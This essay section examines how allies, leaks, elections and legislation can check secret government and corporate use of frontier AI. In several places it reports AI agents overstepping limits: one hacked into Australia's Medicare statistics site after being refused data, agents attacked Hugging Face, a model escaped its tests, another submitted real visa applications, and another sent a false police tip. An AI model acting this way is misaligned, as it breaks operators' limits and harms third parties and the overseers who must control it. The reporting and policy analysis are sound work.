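Allies without nuclear weapons had to settle for consultation. In November 1950 President Truman told reporters that the use of the atomic bomb in Korea was under consideration, and the British prime minister, Clement Attlee, flew to Washington in alarm. Truman privately assured him that he would consult Britain before using the bomb. Truman's advisers kept that promise out of the public statement, which said only that Truman wished to keep the prime minister informed.

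NATO made consultation more regular in December 1966 by creating the Nuclear Planning Group, to which every member except France now belongs. Defence ministers use it to discuss nuclear policy and plans. According to NATO, a nuclear mission by the alliance needs the group's political approval and, if the weapons are American, the US president's authorisation. However, the president can order an American nuclear attack outside NATO's command without asking the group.

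Some allies can also refuse to take part. The United States keeps nuclear bombs in several European countries, and some of their air forces train to drop them. A German government could refuse to send its pilots, but the US president could then send an American bomber or fire a missile.

The group mainly benefits allied governments by keeping them informed, which lets them question plans that might involve nuclear explosions on or near their own territory. Their voters learn much less. Belgium's long-standing policy, for example, is to neither confirm nor deny that American bombs are at one of its air bases.

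### The Five Eyes

The United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand share much of the intelligence they collect from foreign communications. This partnership, called the Five Eyes, grew out of an agreement that Britain and the United States signed in March 1946 and did not publish until 2010. It gives the four smaller members information they could not collect alone.

It can also help agencies avoid limits at home, because each country's law usually protects its own citizens better than foreigners. In 2013 a Canadian judge, Richard Mosley, found that the country's security service had obtained warrants to monitor Canadians abroad without telling the court that it would ask the other partners to help. He held that the service had breached its duty to be frank with the court, and an appeal court agreed. In Britain, a tribunal ruled in 2015 that the arrangements for receiving communications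 from the NSA had been unlawful until December 2014, because the public had not known the rules.

Neither case proves that the partnership exists to evade the law. In 2013, a British parliamentary committee examined GCHQ, Britain's counterpart to the NSA, and found that ministers had signed warrants covering the requests it checked. But the Canadian court discovered the practice only because Mosley noticed hints of it in a watchdog's report. AI could make such exchanges more tempting, because if American law stopped an agency from using AI to analyze Americans' messages, an ally could in theory do it and send back the results.

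Allies can refuse to share intelligence too. In November 2025 CNN reported that Britain had stopped passing on some information about suspected drug boats in the Caribbean because it thought the American strikes on them were illegal. Britain may have avoided complicity, but the strikes continued.

### Britain's access to American models

Britain has no frontier laboratory of its own, although Google's DeepMind is based in London. The British government's AI Security Institute, founded in 2023, tests the leading American models before their release under voluntary agreements with the developers. Narayan, Britain's AI minister, said in his speech *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* (2026) that the institute has over a hundred technical experts. Through their work, the British government learned things about unreleased models that most of Congress did not know.

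That access became less certain in September 2026, when Anthropic released its Mythos 5.1 model only to a set of American organisations. The institute's director, Henry de Zoete, acknowledged in a letter to a parliamentary committee that the institute did not have the model, but said it had tested OpenAI's Astra before release. The Tribune's *Build machines that serve us* quotes the letter as stating that no organisation outside the United States had Mythos 5.1 when it came out. European regulators therefore did not have it either, nor did any European bank or hospital that wanted to use it to check its software. Foreign users had already lost two Anthropic models during the shutdown in June.

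On 24 September Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give new models to the British institute until the American government had tested them. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, which also dealt with the lists of trusted partners. According to Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic's new AI models*, a senior official said the administration wanted to secure American systems before the models went to partners, and that this had been the policy for "every new frontier model". A British official confirmed the request, according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*.

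The reason is understandable, but British hospitals run much of the same software, and they would stay exposed while American officials tested the model under a framework that British voters could not read. *Ο Λευκός Οίκος ζήτησε από τις OpenAI και Anthropic να μην διαθέσουν*, the Greek news site enikos.gr's account of Politico's report, explains that the request also left the companies to either disappoint a government whose testers they had worked with for years or annoy the White House. When Anthropic released the model, it said it was working with the American government to widen access at home and abroad as soon as possible.

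The British government publicly played down the problem and lobbied for a reversal. That week Andy Burnham, the prime minister, promoted the institute at the United Nations as a leader in AI safety. On 11 October the *Telegraph* reported that Washington was again letting developers share models with the institute before release, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026). Narayan announced the next day that the institute was testing the latest generation, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. He partly credited a meeting of AI developers that King Charles had hosted in Scotland.

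Britain changed American policy in less than three weeks, a better result than an ally with no right to the models might expect, but other allies may not be able to match the diplomacy that achieved it. NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy* reports that when reporters asked Narayan how long the access would last, he said a country relying on someone else's technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome". He was still very confident that the tests would continue.

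On 7 September the British House of Commons' Business and Trade Committee (2026) complained to de Zoete that it had asked in July to meet the institute and had waited almost two months for a reply. The institute then proposed a date during a parliamentary recess. The committee gains little from the institute's access to American laboratories if it cannot question the institute's testers.

The institute does sometimes inform the public directly. On 30 November, at Burnham's request, it published a letter warning that there was no reliable evidence that current safety techniques would be adequate for much more capable systems (The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*). Americans could read it too, and their own government's testing centre had stopped publishing research. An ally's agency can therefore tell American voters things their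 own government does not, though the agency might lose its access if it disclosed too much.

Burnham wants the G20, a group of major economies that Britain will chair in 2027, to agree to a "Manchester Compact" on AI. Under it, developers would disclose risks, report incidents quickly and let independent experts check their work. According to *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026), he is for now asking companies to be transparent and offering them the institute's help. Britain cannot yet require them to accept that help.

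### Twelve weeks before Australia heard

Australia learned how little an ally may know even when an American model breaks into its own systems. On 18 June 2026, early on the 19th in Canberra, an OpenAI agent was researching public spending on medicine. A website for statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, refused it some information, so the agent hacked in and read both public and non-public files. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs what happened next from almost 100 pages of official emails and messages:

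- By 12 August OpenAI had recorded the breach internally, after reviewing billions of test and training runs.
- On 10 September it emailed an inbox that Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, keeps for security tips from the public. Staff first saw the message the following afternoon.
- On 15 September the agency confirmed the weakness and took the site offline.
- On 19 September the office of the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, found out.

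Albanese told the public a few days later, at a press conference in New York. The breach did little damage. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patients' records, and the information it obtained included aggregate health statistics and the names of internal files, according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*. But if the agent had changed payments or stolen medical records, the twelve weeks before OpenAI sent its email would have been far more serious. Richard Marles, the deputy prime minister, had even met Sam Altman in September, about a week before OpenAI formally notified the government.

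On 18 September the security chief at Services Australia planned to ask OpenAI not to publish anything about the breach unless both organisations agreed. That might have given the agency time to protect its systems, but it would also have let the agency and a foreign company decide when Australians learned of it.

The Australian parliament did better at finding out what had happened. Senator Fatima Payman requested the documents, and the government released them on 23 November, two months after its announcement. Voters could then see which delays were OpenAI's fault and which were their own government's.

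Punishing the company was harder. The agent had broken no existing law and OpenAI was unlikely to face consequences, according to HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*, a repost of a press report. The government accepted all 18 recommendations of a rapid review, including compulsory reporting of incidents within a time limit. It also plans a dedicated regulator, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). Australia can enforce such rules against OpenAI's business in the country, but it will be harder to find out whether a company in San Francisco has reported every incident.

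### What allies could withhold

Allies have some bargaining power because American laboratories depend on foreign suppliers. According to *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, many steps in making AI chips have only one to three suppliers worldwide, while even the scarcest goods on the main nuclear export list have at least six. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the lithography machines that print the finest patterns on advanced chips. South Korea makes most of the memory those chips need, and Japan makes many of the chemicals used in chipmaking.

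If the Dutch refused to sell more of ASML's machines, the effect would be slow, because laboratories could keep using the chips they already had. Refusing to maintain machines already in use would hurt sooner, but most of the factories that use them to make AI chips are in Taiwan, so those factories' other customers would all suffer too. The machines also contain American components, which gives the US government influence over ASML.

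Countries that host data centres have a more direct power, since they can inspect a site or cut off its electricity. Military bases offer a precedent. Since the early 1950s the British and American governments have described the use of American bases in Britain in an emergency as a joint decision, "in the light of the circumstances prevailing at the time". The wording is vague, but it gives a British prime minister grounds to object. Hosting a data centre gives a country less leverage than hosting a base, because a company that expects interference can copy a model to another country, and the largest sites are in the United States.

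The European Union can also use access to its market as leverage. Its AI Act lets the European Commission demand information about the most capable general-purpose models, test them, restrict their sale and fine their developers up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover. No American law gives Congress or any federal agency such clear powers over a model. But the Act mainly covers models that companies offer in Europe, and it exempts AI used only for military or national security purposes. It would not cover an American agency's secret model, and a laboratory could avoid much of it by keeping a new model out of Europe.

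The United States can also retaliate. In August 2025 Trump threatened tariffs and chip export limits against countries whose digital rules he considered unfair to American companies. Most allies also rely on American troops and intelligence. They would have to act together, even though some would lose more than others. They would also have to act early, because once the United States had a decisive advantage, it could probably find substitutes for the allies' machines or force them to supply more.

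### An allied public-private partnership

Some researchers think allies should use this bargaining power to gain a formal role. In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Haydn Belfield of the University of Cambridge proposes an American-led partnership of allied governments and companies to train frontier models. It would begin with an agreement on a pilot project and expand as the pilot's results justified more money. It would then absorb the remaining projects and finally seek agreements with adversaries. He argues that a joint project would be more legitimate and less open to misuse than one run by a single state or by big technology companies.

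Belfield links the partnership to two other institutions. An International AI Agency would check that each country regulated frontier AI properly, and countries that failed could not import the most advanced chips. The threat of losing those imports gives allies a strong reason to join, but it gives a weaker one to the United States, which designs most of the chips and has plenty of them. Belfield expects all this to take years or decades. He also assumes progress will keep requiring enormous amounts of computing. If developers learned to train frontier models with far less computing or across many small sites, governments would find it much harder to combine the projects.

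### A treaty modelled on Intelsat

Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI* includes a draft treaty for a project modelled on Intelsat, an international organisation founded in 1964 to own and run communications satellites. The American member held about 61 per cent of Intelsat at first, but a permanent agreement in 1973 limited any member to 40 per cent of the votes. The United States had accepted a smaller say as other countries joined and the technology matured.

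Nine countries would found the AI project: the Five Eyes members, plus the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany for their part in making chips. Other countries, including China, could join by investing. Taiwan could invest under the name "Chinese Taipei". Members would agree not to train very large models outside the project without its permission. The project would hire one or more companies to build AGI and would own the resulting models.

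A country's votes would match its share of the equity. The United States would hold 52 per cent, and the other eight founders would together hold 15 per cent. The treaty reserves another 10 per cent for all countries in good standing, meaning those that have not secretly trained large models or attacked members. Other investors could buy the last 23 per cent, but companies that bought shares would get no votes.

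Ordinary decisions would need a simple majority, so the United States could make them alone. Major decisions would need two-thirds of the votes. Such decisions include when to release a model, which company builds it and what limits to place on its values, such as a ban on loyalty to one country or person. In Forethought's summary of the plan, two-thirds of the founders must also agree, but the draft treaty omits this condition.

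Suppose the US government wants to deploy a model that can find flaws in almost any country's software. The other Five Eyes members support deployment, and the four chip-making founders object. For simplicity, assume that governments hold all the equity, all of it carries votes, and the eight smaller founders have equal shares.

| Voters | For | Against |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 52 | 0 |
| Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand | 7.5 | 0 |
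| Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany | 0 | 7.5 |
| Other countries | 8 | 25 |
| Total | 67.5 | 32.5 |

The proposal passes under the draft treaty because it has just over two-thirds of the votes, even though the countries with the most control over the chip supply opposed it. It fails under the rule in the summary, which requires six of the nine founders to agree, because only five do. Whether the allies who supply the chips can block important decisions therefore depends on that requirement, which the draft treaty omits.

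The draft has a bigger gap in the period before anyone buys the last 23 per cent of the equity, when governments would hold only 77 per cent. If the treaty counted votes as a share of that 77 per cent, the United States' 52 per cent stake would give it about 67.5 per cent of the votes, enough to pass a major decision alone. The same would happen if companies bought all the remaining shares, since those shares have no votes. A cap on any one country's votes, like the one Intelsat adopted later, would prevent this, but Forethought doubts that the United States would accept less influence.

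Allies could also stop the project physically. Half of its data centres would be outside the United States, and every founder's leadership would have access to switches that shut data centres down. Each founder would hold part of the encrypted model weights, so no country could easily take a complete copy. These measures could protect a small ally better than its votes would, provided they worked against the United States, which would have the other half of the data centres. Forethought concedes that the United States may not accept the switches, and offers a milder version in which each founder could destroy only its own chips.

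Another reason Forethought prefers a coalition is that few leaders of democracies want to be dictators, so the median leader of a group is less likely to want to be one than a leader picked at random. But the median leader would not control this project's ordinary decisions, because the American government would have a majority by itself. The treaty's list of major decisions also omits what a member's agencies do with a model after the project deploys it.

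### Why Washington might accept or refuse

The United States would get a good deal from the Intelsat plan. Its allies would share the cost, give it priority for chips and agree not to build rival projects, while the United States controlled most decisions. It might also be easier to recruit foreign researchers who were afraid of purely American control. Forethought says allies could add to the pressure by threatening to withhold equipment, ban their citizens from working on American projects or start an AI equivalent of Airbus, the European aircraft maker. It admits such threats are far from likely today, but expects governments to take greater risks if they believed AGI was close and missing out could leave them powerless.

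An American president could reasonably refuse such a plan. The country already has the leading laboratories, and a committee of nine governments might be slow in an emergency or leak secrets to a rival. Trump dismissed worldwide regulation of AI as a "globalist scheme" in September. Allied safeguards would also limit what the president could do with AI, so a president who wanted unchecked power at home would have a strong reason to keep allies out. The Forethought writer who proposed the plan has become more hesitant about it since, partly because he now thinks a milder intelligence explosion is more likely than he did then.

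Congress would have a strong claim to be involved. It ended the Quebec Agreement without realising it, which could not happen with a treaty the Senate had approved in public. Legislators in the other countries could also debate their own membership. A treaty would not fully protect the arrangement, though, because presidents have withdrawn from treaties without asking the Senate, as George W. Bush did from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002.

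American voters might also object to a foreign veto. They could not remove a Dutch or Japanese minister who blocked a use of AI that Congress had approved. Allied voters could remove their own minister, but only over votes that their government disclosed. An allied veto can stop an American president from abusing AI, but it does not give Americans any more power to authorise or reverse what their government does.

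## Can leaks, elections and later review keep secret power accountable?

An allied veto would not help Americans control their own government, but they might still find out what it had done and punish the people responsible. Watergate shows how well this can work. In June 1972 burglars working for President Richard Nixon's re-election campaign broke into the Democratic Party's headquarters in Washington. Mark Felt, the FBI's second-in-command, secretly guided a *Washington Post* reporter covering the case. Nixon still won 49 states that November. But in 1973 a Senate committee learned that he taped his conversations, and in July 1974 the Supreme Court ordered him to hand over the tapes. He resigned about two weeks later, and several of his closest aides went to prison, including John Mitchell, his former attorney general.

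### Did anyone constrain the presidency after 2001?

Jack Goldsmith, who objected to parts of the Stellar Wind surveillance programme as a government lawyer, argues in *Power and Constraint* (2012) that presidents after 2001 faced close scrutiny. In his account, government lawyers, inspectors general, reporters, human rights groups and judges made one another more effective. In 2004, for example, the CIA's inspector general criticised the agency's interrogations in a secret report. The *Washington Post* disclosed the CIA's secret prisons in November 2005. In June 2006 lawyers for a prisoner at Guantánamo Bay persuaded the Supreme Court that the Geneva Conventions gave suspected terrorists some protection. That September President George W. Bush admitted that the prisons existed and said the CIA no longer held anyone in them.

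Barack Obama kept many of Bush's security policies after he took office in 2009, although he had campaigned against some of them. Goldsmith counts this as a success for the network, because by then the courts and Congress had corrected many of the policies or given them a proper legal basis.

Michael Glennon, a law professor, explains the same continuity very differently in *National Security and Double Government* (2014). He borrows an idea from Walter Bagehot, a Victorian writer who distinguished the parts of the English constitution that impressed the public from the parts that governed. In Glennon's account, Americans elect presidents and legislators, but a network of senior security officials makes most of the policy. He calls congressional oversight "dysfunctional" and presidential control "nominal". His long list of policies that survived the 2008 election includes military detention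 without trial, cyber attacks on Iran and every covert action programme that Bush handed over.

The list proves less than Glennon suggests, since a president may keep a policy because he agrees with it. Glennon also cites a count of six times as many drone strikes in Pakistan under Obama as under Bush, which is a large change. *Review of Michael J. Glennon, National Security and Double Government* calls his theory only partly correct and notes that the White House led policy changes on Iran, Israel and Cuba. Since 2025 Trump has dismissed inspectors general, removed most of a surveillance watchdog's members and banned a major AI supplier, so an election can change how the security agencies work.

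Glennon is more convincing about programmes that stayed secret. Voters in 2008 knew about the CIA's interrogations, and Obama banned the harsh methods within days of taking office. Hardly any voters knew for certain that the NSA was collecting their telephone records, and Obama let the collection continue for more than four years, until Edward Snowden's leak. Goldsmith's network had not stopped the collection when his book came out. Voters can also miss facts that journalists already have. *The New York Times* had a draft of its story on Bush's wiretapping before the 2004 election, but did not publish it until more than a year after he won.

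### Secrets with public rules

In *Democratic Secrecy*, the political theorist Dennis Thompson (1999) treated government secrecy as a conflict within democracy, because citizens may want policies that work only in secret. He argued that officials may keep something secret if the decision to keep it secret is public. Citizens could then debate the rules beforehand and check the results later. Under a version of this test that Thompson wrote with Amy Gutmann, a government would need public approval to have secret prisons but could hide their locations.

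Trump's June order on frontier models partly meets this standard. It discloses that the government's tests of cyber ability are classified, so voters can debate whether they should be. But the government has withheld the entire seven-page framework that contains the rules for reviewing models.

In his 2007 article *On Combating the Abuse of State Secrecy*, Rahul Sagar doubts that such a test can restrain officials who want to avoid it. Some secrets lose their value once outsiders know they exist. For example, a government that has found a way into a rival's network cannot hold a public debate on whether to use it. The executive, whose conduct is in question, normally judges how much officials can safely say. It can therefore give reasons so general that citizens learn almost nothing from them.

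Later events have supported Thompson on one of his examples, and they show that legislators can sometimes force more openness than officials say is safe. For decades, officials refused to publish even the total budget of the intelligence agencies, arguing that this would lead to questions about the details. In 2007 Congress made them publish it every year, with no obvious harm.

Governments also defend secrecy as necessary for the country's survival. Mokrosinska argues in *Necessary but Illegitimate* that necessity does not make a secret democratically legitimate. The distinction matters in a race for AI because officials who expect the winner to dominate the world could call almost any secret necessary.

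### Why governments tolerate leaks

Sagar thinks the usual overseers have the same weakness as the executive, because citizens cannot see whether they are doing their job. Judges usually defer to the government, and legislators on a secret committee cannot object in public. The committee may also protect the president if his party has a majority on it, or use secrets against him if the other party does. In 2006, after newspapers had revealed the wiretapping, Senator Ron Wyden joked that he knew little because he was only on the Intelligence Committee.

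This leaves leaks, which do not depend on the executive's good faith. Sagar notes that Americans could debate warrantless surveillance and the secret transfer of prisoners because newspapers had published leaks about them. But he dislikes relying on unelected people whose sources the public cannot check. Before the invasion of Iraq, anonymous sources helped Judith Miller of *The New York Times* publish false claims about Iraqi weapons.

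In his book *Secrets and Leaks* (2013), Sagar accepts that an official may sometimes be justified in disclosing secrets without permission, under strict conditions:

- The disclosure reveals an abuse of public authority.
- The evidence for the abuse is clear and convincing.
- The harm to national security is not out of proportion to the benefit.
- The official discloses no more than necessary.
- The official is willing to be identified, so that the public can judge his motives.

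Snowden named himself within days, and his first document was good evidence of bulk collection. But judges had secretly approved the programme, so he could not show that it was clearly an abuse. He also copied far more files than he needed to reveal it. Sagar would keep unauthorised disclosure illegal in any case. In *Live and Let Leak*, a review of Sagar's book, Shafer (2014) finds the proposals too restrictive and impractical, and thinks Sagar overestimates the damage leaks cause. Officials can rarely be sure beforehand that a leak will satisfy all five conditions, so many who should speak would probably stay silent.

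Presidents constantly complain about leaks but have seldom prosecuted anyone for them. *The Leaky Leviathan* (Pozen, 2013) argues that this is because senior officials find leaks useful. Officials leak to test ideas, explain policies and fight rivals inside the government. They also plant stories anonymously, which readers will believe only if some leaks are real. If prosecutors punished every real leak, readers would know that any unpunished leak had come from the White House. *Leaks*, a summary of the argument from the Federation of American Scientists, adds that even an unwelcome leak can act as a safety valve and make the system of secrecy easier to accept. Sagar (2013) replied that leaks continue mainly because legal, technical and political limits make them hard to stop.

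Potential leakers have more reason to fear being caught and prosecuted than they once did. Glennon counts three prosecutions of leakers under the Espionage Act in 92 years, then eight in Obama's first term. Investigators have also become better at finding sources. In 2017 Reality Winner, an NSA contractor, sent one classified report to a news site. The agency's records showed that only six people had printed it, and that only she had emailed the site from a work computer. A judge sentenced her to more than five years in prison. The detailed logs that could help Congress oversee AI could also help an agency find anyone who talks to Congress or the press, and an AI model could search those logs very quickly.

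### How long exposure took

The table shows how long four surveillance and disruption programmes stayed hidden.

| Programme | From start to exposure | Delay | Presidential elections in between | What changed | Who was punished |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COINTELPRO | August 1956 to March 1971 | 14½ years | 4 | The FBI ended it in April 1971 | Nobody |
| SHAMROCK | August 1945 to 1975 | 30 years | 7 | The NSA ended it in May 1975 | Nobody |
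| Warrantless wiretapping | October 2001 to December 2005 | 4 years | 1 | The FISA Court took over in 2007, and Congress authorised a version in 2008 | No official |
| Telephone records | October 2001 to June 2013 | Almost 12 years | 3 | Bulk collection ended in November 2015 | No official, but prosecutors charged Snowden |

Permanent overseers exposed none of these programmes. Activists revealed the first by breaking into a small FBI office in Media, Pennsylvania, and mailing the stolen files to newspapers and legislators. One file had the word "COINTELPRO" on it, and Carl Stern, an NBC reporter, sued under the Freedom of Information Act to find out what it meant. He received his first documents in December 1973. The Church Committee, a temporary inquiry, made SHAMROCK public.

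The date when the NSA's collection of telephone records became public is arguable, because *USA Today* reported in May 2006 that the agency was building a database of Americans' calls. But a leak achieves much less if nobody can produce a document. The government did not confirm the report, some companies denied taking part, and the programme continued for years.

The table also cannot include programmes that are still secret, so it may understate the usual delay. It leaves out faster exposures too. On 29 October 2026 *The New York Times* reported that American intelligence officials had concluded that a former executive at Megaspeed, a large buyer of Nvidia's chips, was a Chinese intelligence asset. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that the Commerce Department addressed a loophole in its rules on renting chips abroad on 16 November and put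 Megaspeed on a trade blacklist a week later. The country can still correct a mistake in weeks if officials from both parties already want to.

### What two years would mean for AI

Delay matters more when the technology changes quickly. A common measure of AI progress is the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that a model can complete half the time. By some recent estimates, this length doubles about every four months. At that rate, AI would go from one-hour tasks to 64-hour tasks after two years, and after four years to tasks of about 4,000 hours, which is roughly two years of full-time work for one person.

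This calculation only extrapolates a contested trend. If the doubling time were seven months, as it was on average over a longer period, the increase would be about 11-fold in two years and 116-fold in four. Over the time it took to expose the telephone programme, the four-month rate would give a factor of more than 30 billion, which is not a credible forecast. The tasks are mostly in software, and a model that can handle tasks 64 times longer does not give its owner 64 times as much power.

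Even so, congressional elections are two years apart, and Nixon resigned a little over two years after the Watergate burglary. At either rate, a model investigated for that long would be much weaker than those in use when the investigators reported. Their findings could still show who had lied or broken the law, but might not help much in deciding what to do about the newer models.

### When correction can come late

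Late correction works best when the harm is reversible. The NSA could stop collecting telephone records, and a new defence secretary could put limits on military AI back into a contract. But a court can't bring back someone who has died in an attack, and nobody can recall a model's weights once thieves have copied them. Sagar cites Alexis de Tocqueville's warning that although democracies learn from experience, some nations may not survive long enough to benefit.

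Exposure can hold the people responsible to account only if they still depend on voters, courts or the legislature. Nixon needed senators to keep him in office and officials to carry out his orders, and he risked losing both if he defied the Supreme Court. A president whose AI had replaced many of those officials might survive exposure. He could also use the years before exposure to make sure he won the election in which voters would otherwise have punished him.

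Later review depends on elections in another way, because a new president may decide which of their predecessor's secrets to release. In 2001 George W. Bush gave sitting and former presidents more power to withhold presidential papers, shortly before many of Ronald Reagan's were due to become public. Obama reopened the files by revoking that order on his first full day in office, but he could have kept them closed.

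The threat of punishment might deter officials even when correction comes too late. Judging by the table, they have little reason to fear prison, though they may fear losing their jobs or reputations. People who expose secrets often take a bigger personal risk than the officials do.

### Laboratory staff who speak out

For AI, those people may be engineers. When Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024, he risked losing nearly $2 million in shares by refusing to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company. OpenAI backed down after press coverage. That June he and 12 other current and former staff of OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed a public letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". They complained that confidentiality agreements stopped them from raising concerns, and that ordinary whistleblower laws did not help because the dangers they feared were not yet illegal.

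*Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) describes a more recent dispute. In January 2026 OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive a few weeks after she objected to a product launch. The company said the dismissal had nothing to do with her objections and accused her of discriminating against a male colleague, which she denies. Outsiders cannot tell who is right, and this uncertainty may discourage her former colleagues from raising objections.

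Public warnings can still have an effect. In September, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and warned that AI could kill everyone. Wiblin, who hosts the 80,000 Hours podcast, thinks Coxon's resignation and the attack on Hugging Face did more than anything else to build support in Congress for action. But voters can't learn from a general warning that a particular secret system exists, or who is using it.

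The main federal whistleblower law protects government employees, and laws for private companies mostly cover specific kinds of wrongdoing. California protects laboratory staff who report a catastrophic risk, which it defines as one that could cause more than 50 deaths or injuries or $1 billion in damage. Sayidali and colleagues conclude that it is unclear whether the law would have protected an OpenAI employee who had warned the government that a model might escape its tests and reach another company's systems, as one did in July.

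In May 2025, Senator Chuck Grassley, a Republican, proposed a bill that would protect staff who reported a "substantial and specific danger" to public safety, public health or national security, even if no one had broken a law. It would also cover former employees and contractors. He tried to get it through the Senate quickly in late September 2026, but it was still pending on 5 November, according to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026).

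The bill would help most with dangers inside a company. An engineer who worked on a classified contract could still go to prison for telling a newspaper about it. Intelligence contractors can lawfully take urgent concerns to Congress through an inspector general, but a president who wanted to hide a programme could dismiss the inspector general first.

### What voters want

Opinion polls suggest that most Americans want tighter control of AI. National Law Review's *Blue Wave, New AI Rules?* cites an October survey in which 66 per cent of registered voters wanted more regulation. Wiblin reports that four in five Americans, including almost 80 per cent of Republicans, would keep safety rules even if they slowed development. About 67 per cent think AI is advancing too quickly, and 2 per cent too slowly. Question wording can affect such figures, but it would take a very large effect to produce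 a majority for faster development.

AI's influence on the midterm election results is harder to judge. According to Lau and colleagues, more than half of voters said in an NBC exit poll that "AI and data centers" had weighed heavily on their choice. That phrase combines two subjects, and many people worry about data centres because of electricity bills. Associated Press' *Data Center Bill Falls Short in Senate as Lawmakers Take Final Votes* (2026) reports that about six in ten Americans support limiting new ones. NPR's *Democrats win full control of Congress* (2026) describes a campaign mainly about living costs and corruption. Voters clearly wanted a change, but the result does not show what they would have thought of the government's secret decisions about AI.

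### What a veto leaves Congress able to do

By 1 December Democrats had won at least 259 of the 435 House seats and 56 of the 100 Senate seats in the Congress that meets in January 2027. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, so Democrats will need four Republicans to pass one over determined opposition. Trump has promised to become "Mr. Veto", and overriding him takes 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate, according to Akin's *A Political Shakeup* (2026), a law firm's summary. On the 1 December results, Democrats voting together would still need 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate.

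Some measures might attract that many. Wiblin thinks there are signs of large majorities for protecting whistleblowers and making companies report incidents to Congress, though probably not for rules strict enough to slow the laboratories down. Democrats are divided over whether to license AI companies, tax them or make them liable for harm. Congress can also put AI rules into a budget or the annual defence bill, which a president is reluctant to veto because the government needs the money. But Democrats would share the blame for a shutdown, so they could not fight over every demand.

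Democrats can use other powers without Trump's agreement. The Senate can reject his nominees, and either chamber can hold hearings, issue subpoenas (legal orders to testify or produce documents) or refuse to fund a programme. National Law Review reports that Democratic committee leaders in the House have already asked five laboratories to tell Congress about safety incidents within 48 hours of detecting them. From January their committees could require executives to explain under oath which models they are training and which test results they have not published. This would largely meet the first of the four tests, knowing of a decision, at least for decisions the companies make.

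Legislators may themselves hinder congressional oversight of AI. Lau and colleagues report that some incoming committee leaders were lobbying against a special House panel on AI because it would take subjects away from their committees. In the Senate, Chris Van Hollen supported a joint committee on AI but lost the 1 December contest for Democratic leader to Chuck Schumer, who had not said what he thought of the idea.

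The White House will be harder to question than the companies. The Justice Department, which answers to the president, decides whether to prosecute an official who defies Congress, so legislators usually have to sue. In April 2019 a House committee subpoenaed Don McGahn, Trump's former White House counsel. After litigation, he testified in June 2021. By then Trump had left office and the Congress that issued the subpoena had ended.

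## Which rules would give elected bodies a working check?

The House took two years to get Don McGahn's testimony because it had to ask for it and then sue. A statute could instead require companies and officials to report on a fixed timetable and get approval for some uses of AI, and penalize them if they don't. Several American laws and bills do part of this.

| Measure | Main requirement | Status in early December 2026 |
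|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Published safety plans, incident reports, summaries of risks from internal use | In force since January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | Published safety plans, incident reports within 72 hours | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Independent audits | State law |
| AI Incident Reporting Act | Reports to the Commerce Department within seven days | Introduced in the House by late June |
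| FRONTIER Act | Published risk plans, incident reports, independent review | With a House committee while a co-author rewrites it |
| S. 5601 | Security reports from the Pentagon's largest AI suppliers | With a Senate committee since September |
| Senate talks on model review | Proof of reasonable care, government testing, power to block a model | No agreed text known |

Neither chamber seems to have passed any of the federal bills. They all lapse when this Congress ends in January, though their sponsors can reintroduce them.

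### Reporting what happened

In October 2026 Anthropic disclosed that a model it was testing had submitted 20 incomplete visa applications to the State Department. The model was supposed to fill in a practice form, but that form failed to load and the model found the real one. Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, thinks the episode fits the definition of a "control incident" that three federal agencies published that month. A control incident happens when an AI agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and breaks through limits set by its operator, even if it harms no outsider. The agencies also want reports of near misses, but their guidance is voluntary.

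The AI Incident Reporting Act would require developers to report incidents within seven days of discovering them. The Commerce Department would decide which models were dangerous enough to cover. In the most serious cases, the department would have 48 hours to tell congressional leaders and committee chairs, according to the Gladewater Mirror's *Moran introduces AI Incident Reporting Act to keep tabs on artificial intelligence*, which carries the sponsor's announcement. Evidence that a model can speed up the development of stronger AI would count as an incident, so developers could have to report on models the public has never heard of.

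OpenAI worked out on 20 July that its agents had probably attacked Hugging Face. Under the bill, it would have had until 27 July to tell the department, and Congress would have heard by about 29 July. Such a report is of little use when the victim has already gone public, but it would be valuable when the victim has noticed nothing. However, the deadline is counted from the day the company discovers the incident. One of Anthropic's models sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police in July, and the company did not detect it until late September. The department could also protect a favoured company by applying the rules to few models or classifying few incidents as serious. Sending each report to the department and a congressional committee at the same time would prevent this.

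S. 5601 would apply a similar duty to the Pentagon's largest AI suppliers. They would have 72 hours to report an acute risk to national security, and the defence secretary would then have seven days to tell the armed services committees, according to The Vanguard USA's *Senate bill S. 5601 targets Pentagon AI supplier security*. The bill deals with spies, theft and sabotage, but would not require anyone to tell Congress how the Pentagon uses the models.

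California's SB 53 already requires developers to report critical safety incidents to the state's emergency office within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone faces an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Only developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also send summaries of risks from internal use. SB 53 exempts these documents from the state's open-records law, so the public cannot request them, but officials may pass incident reports to the legislature.

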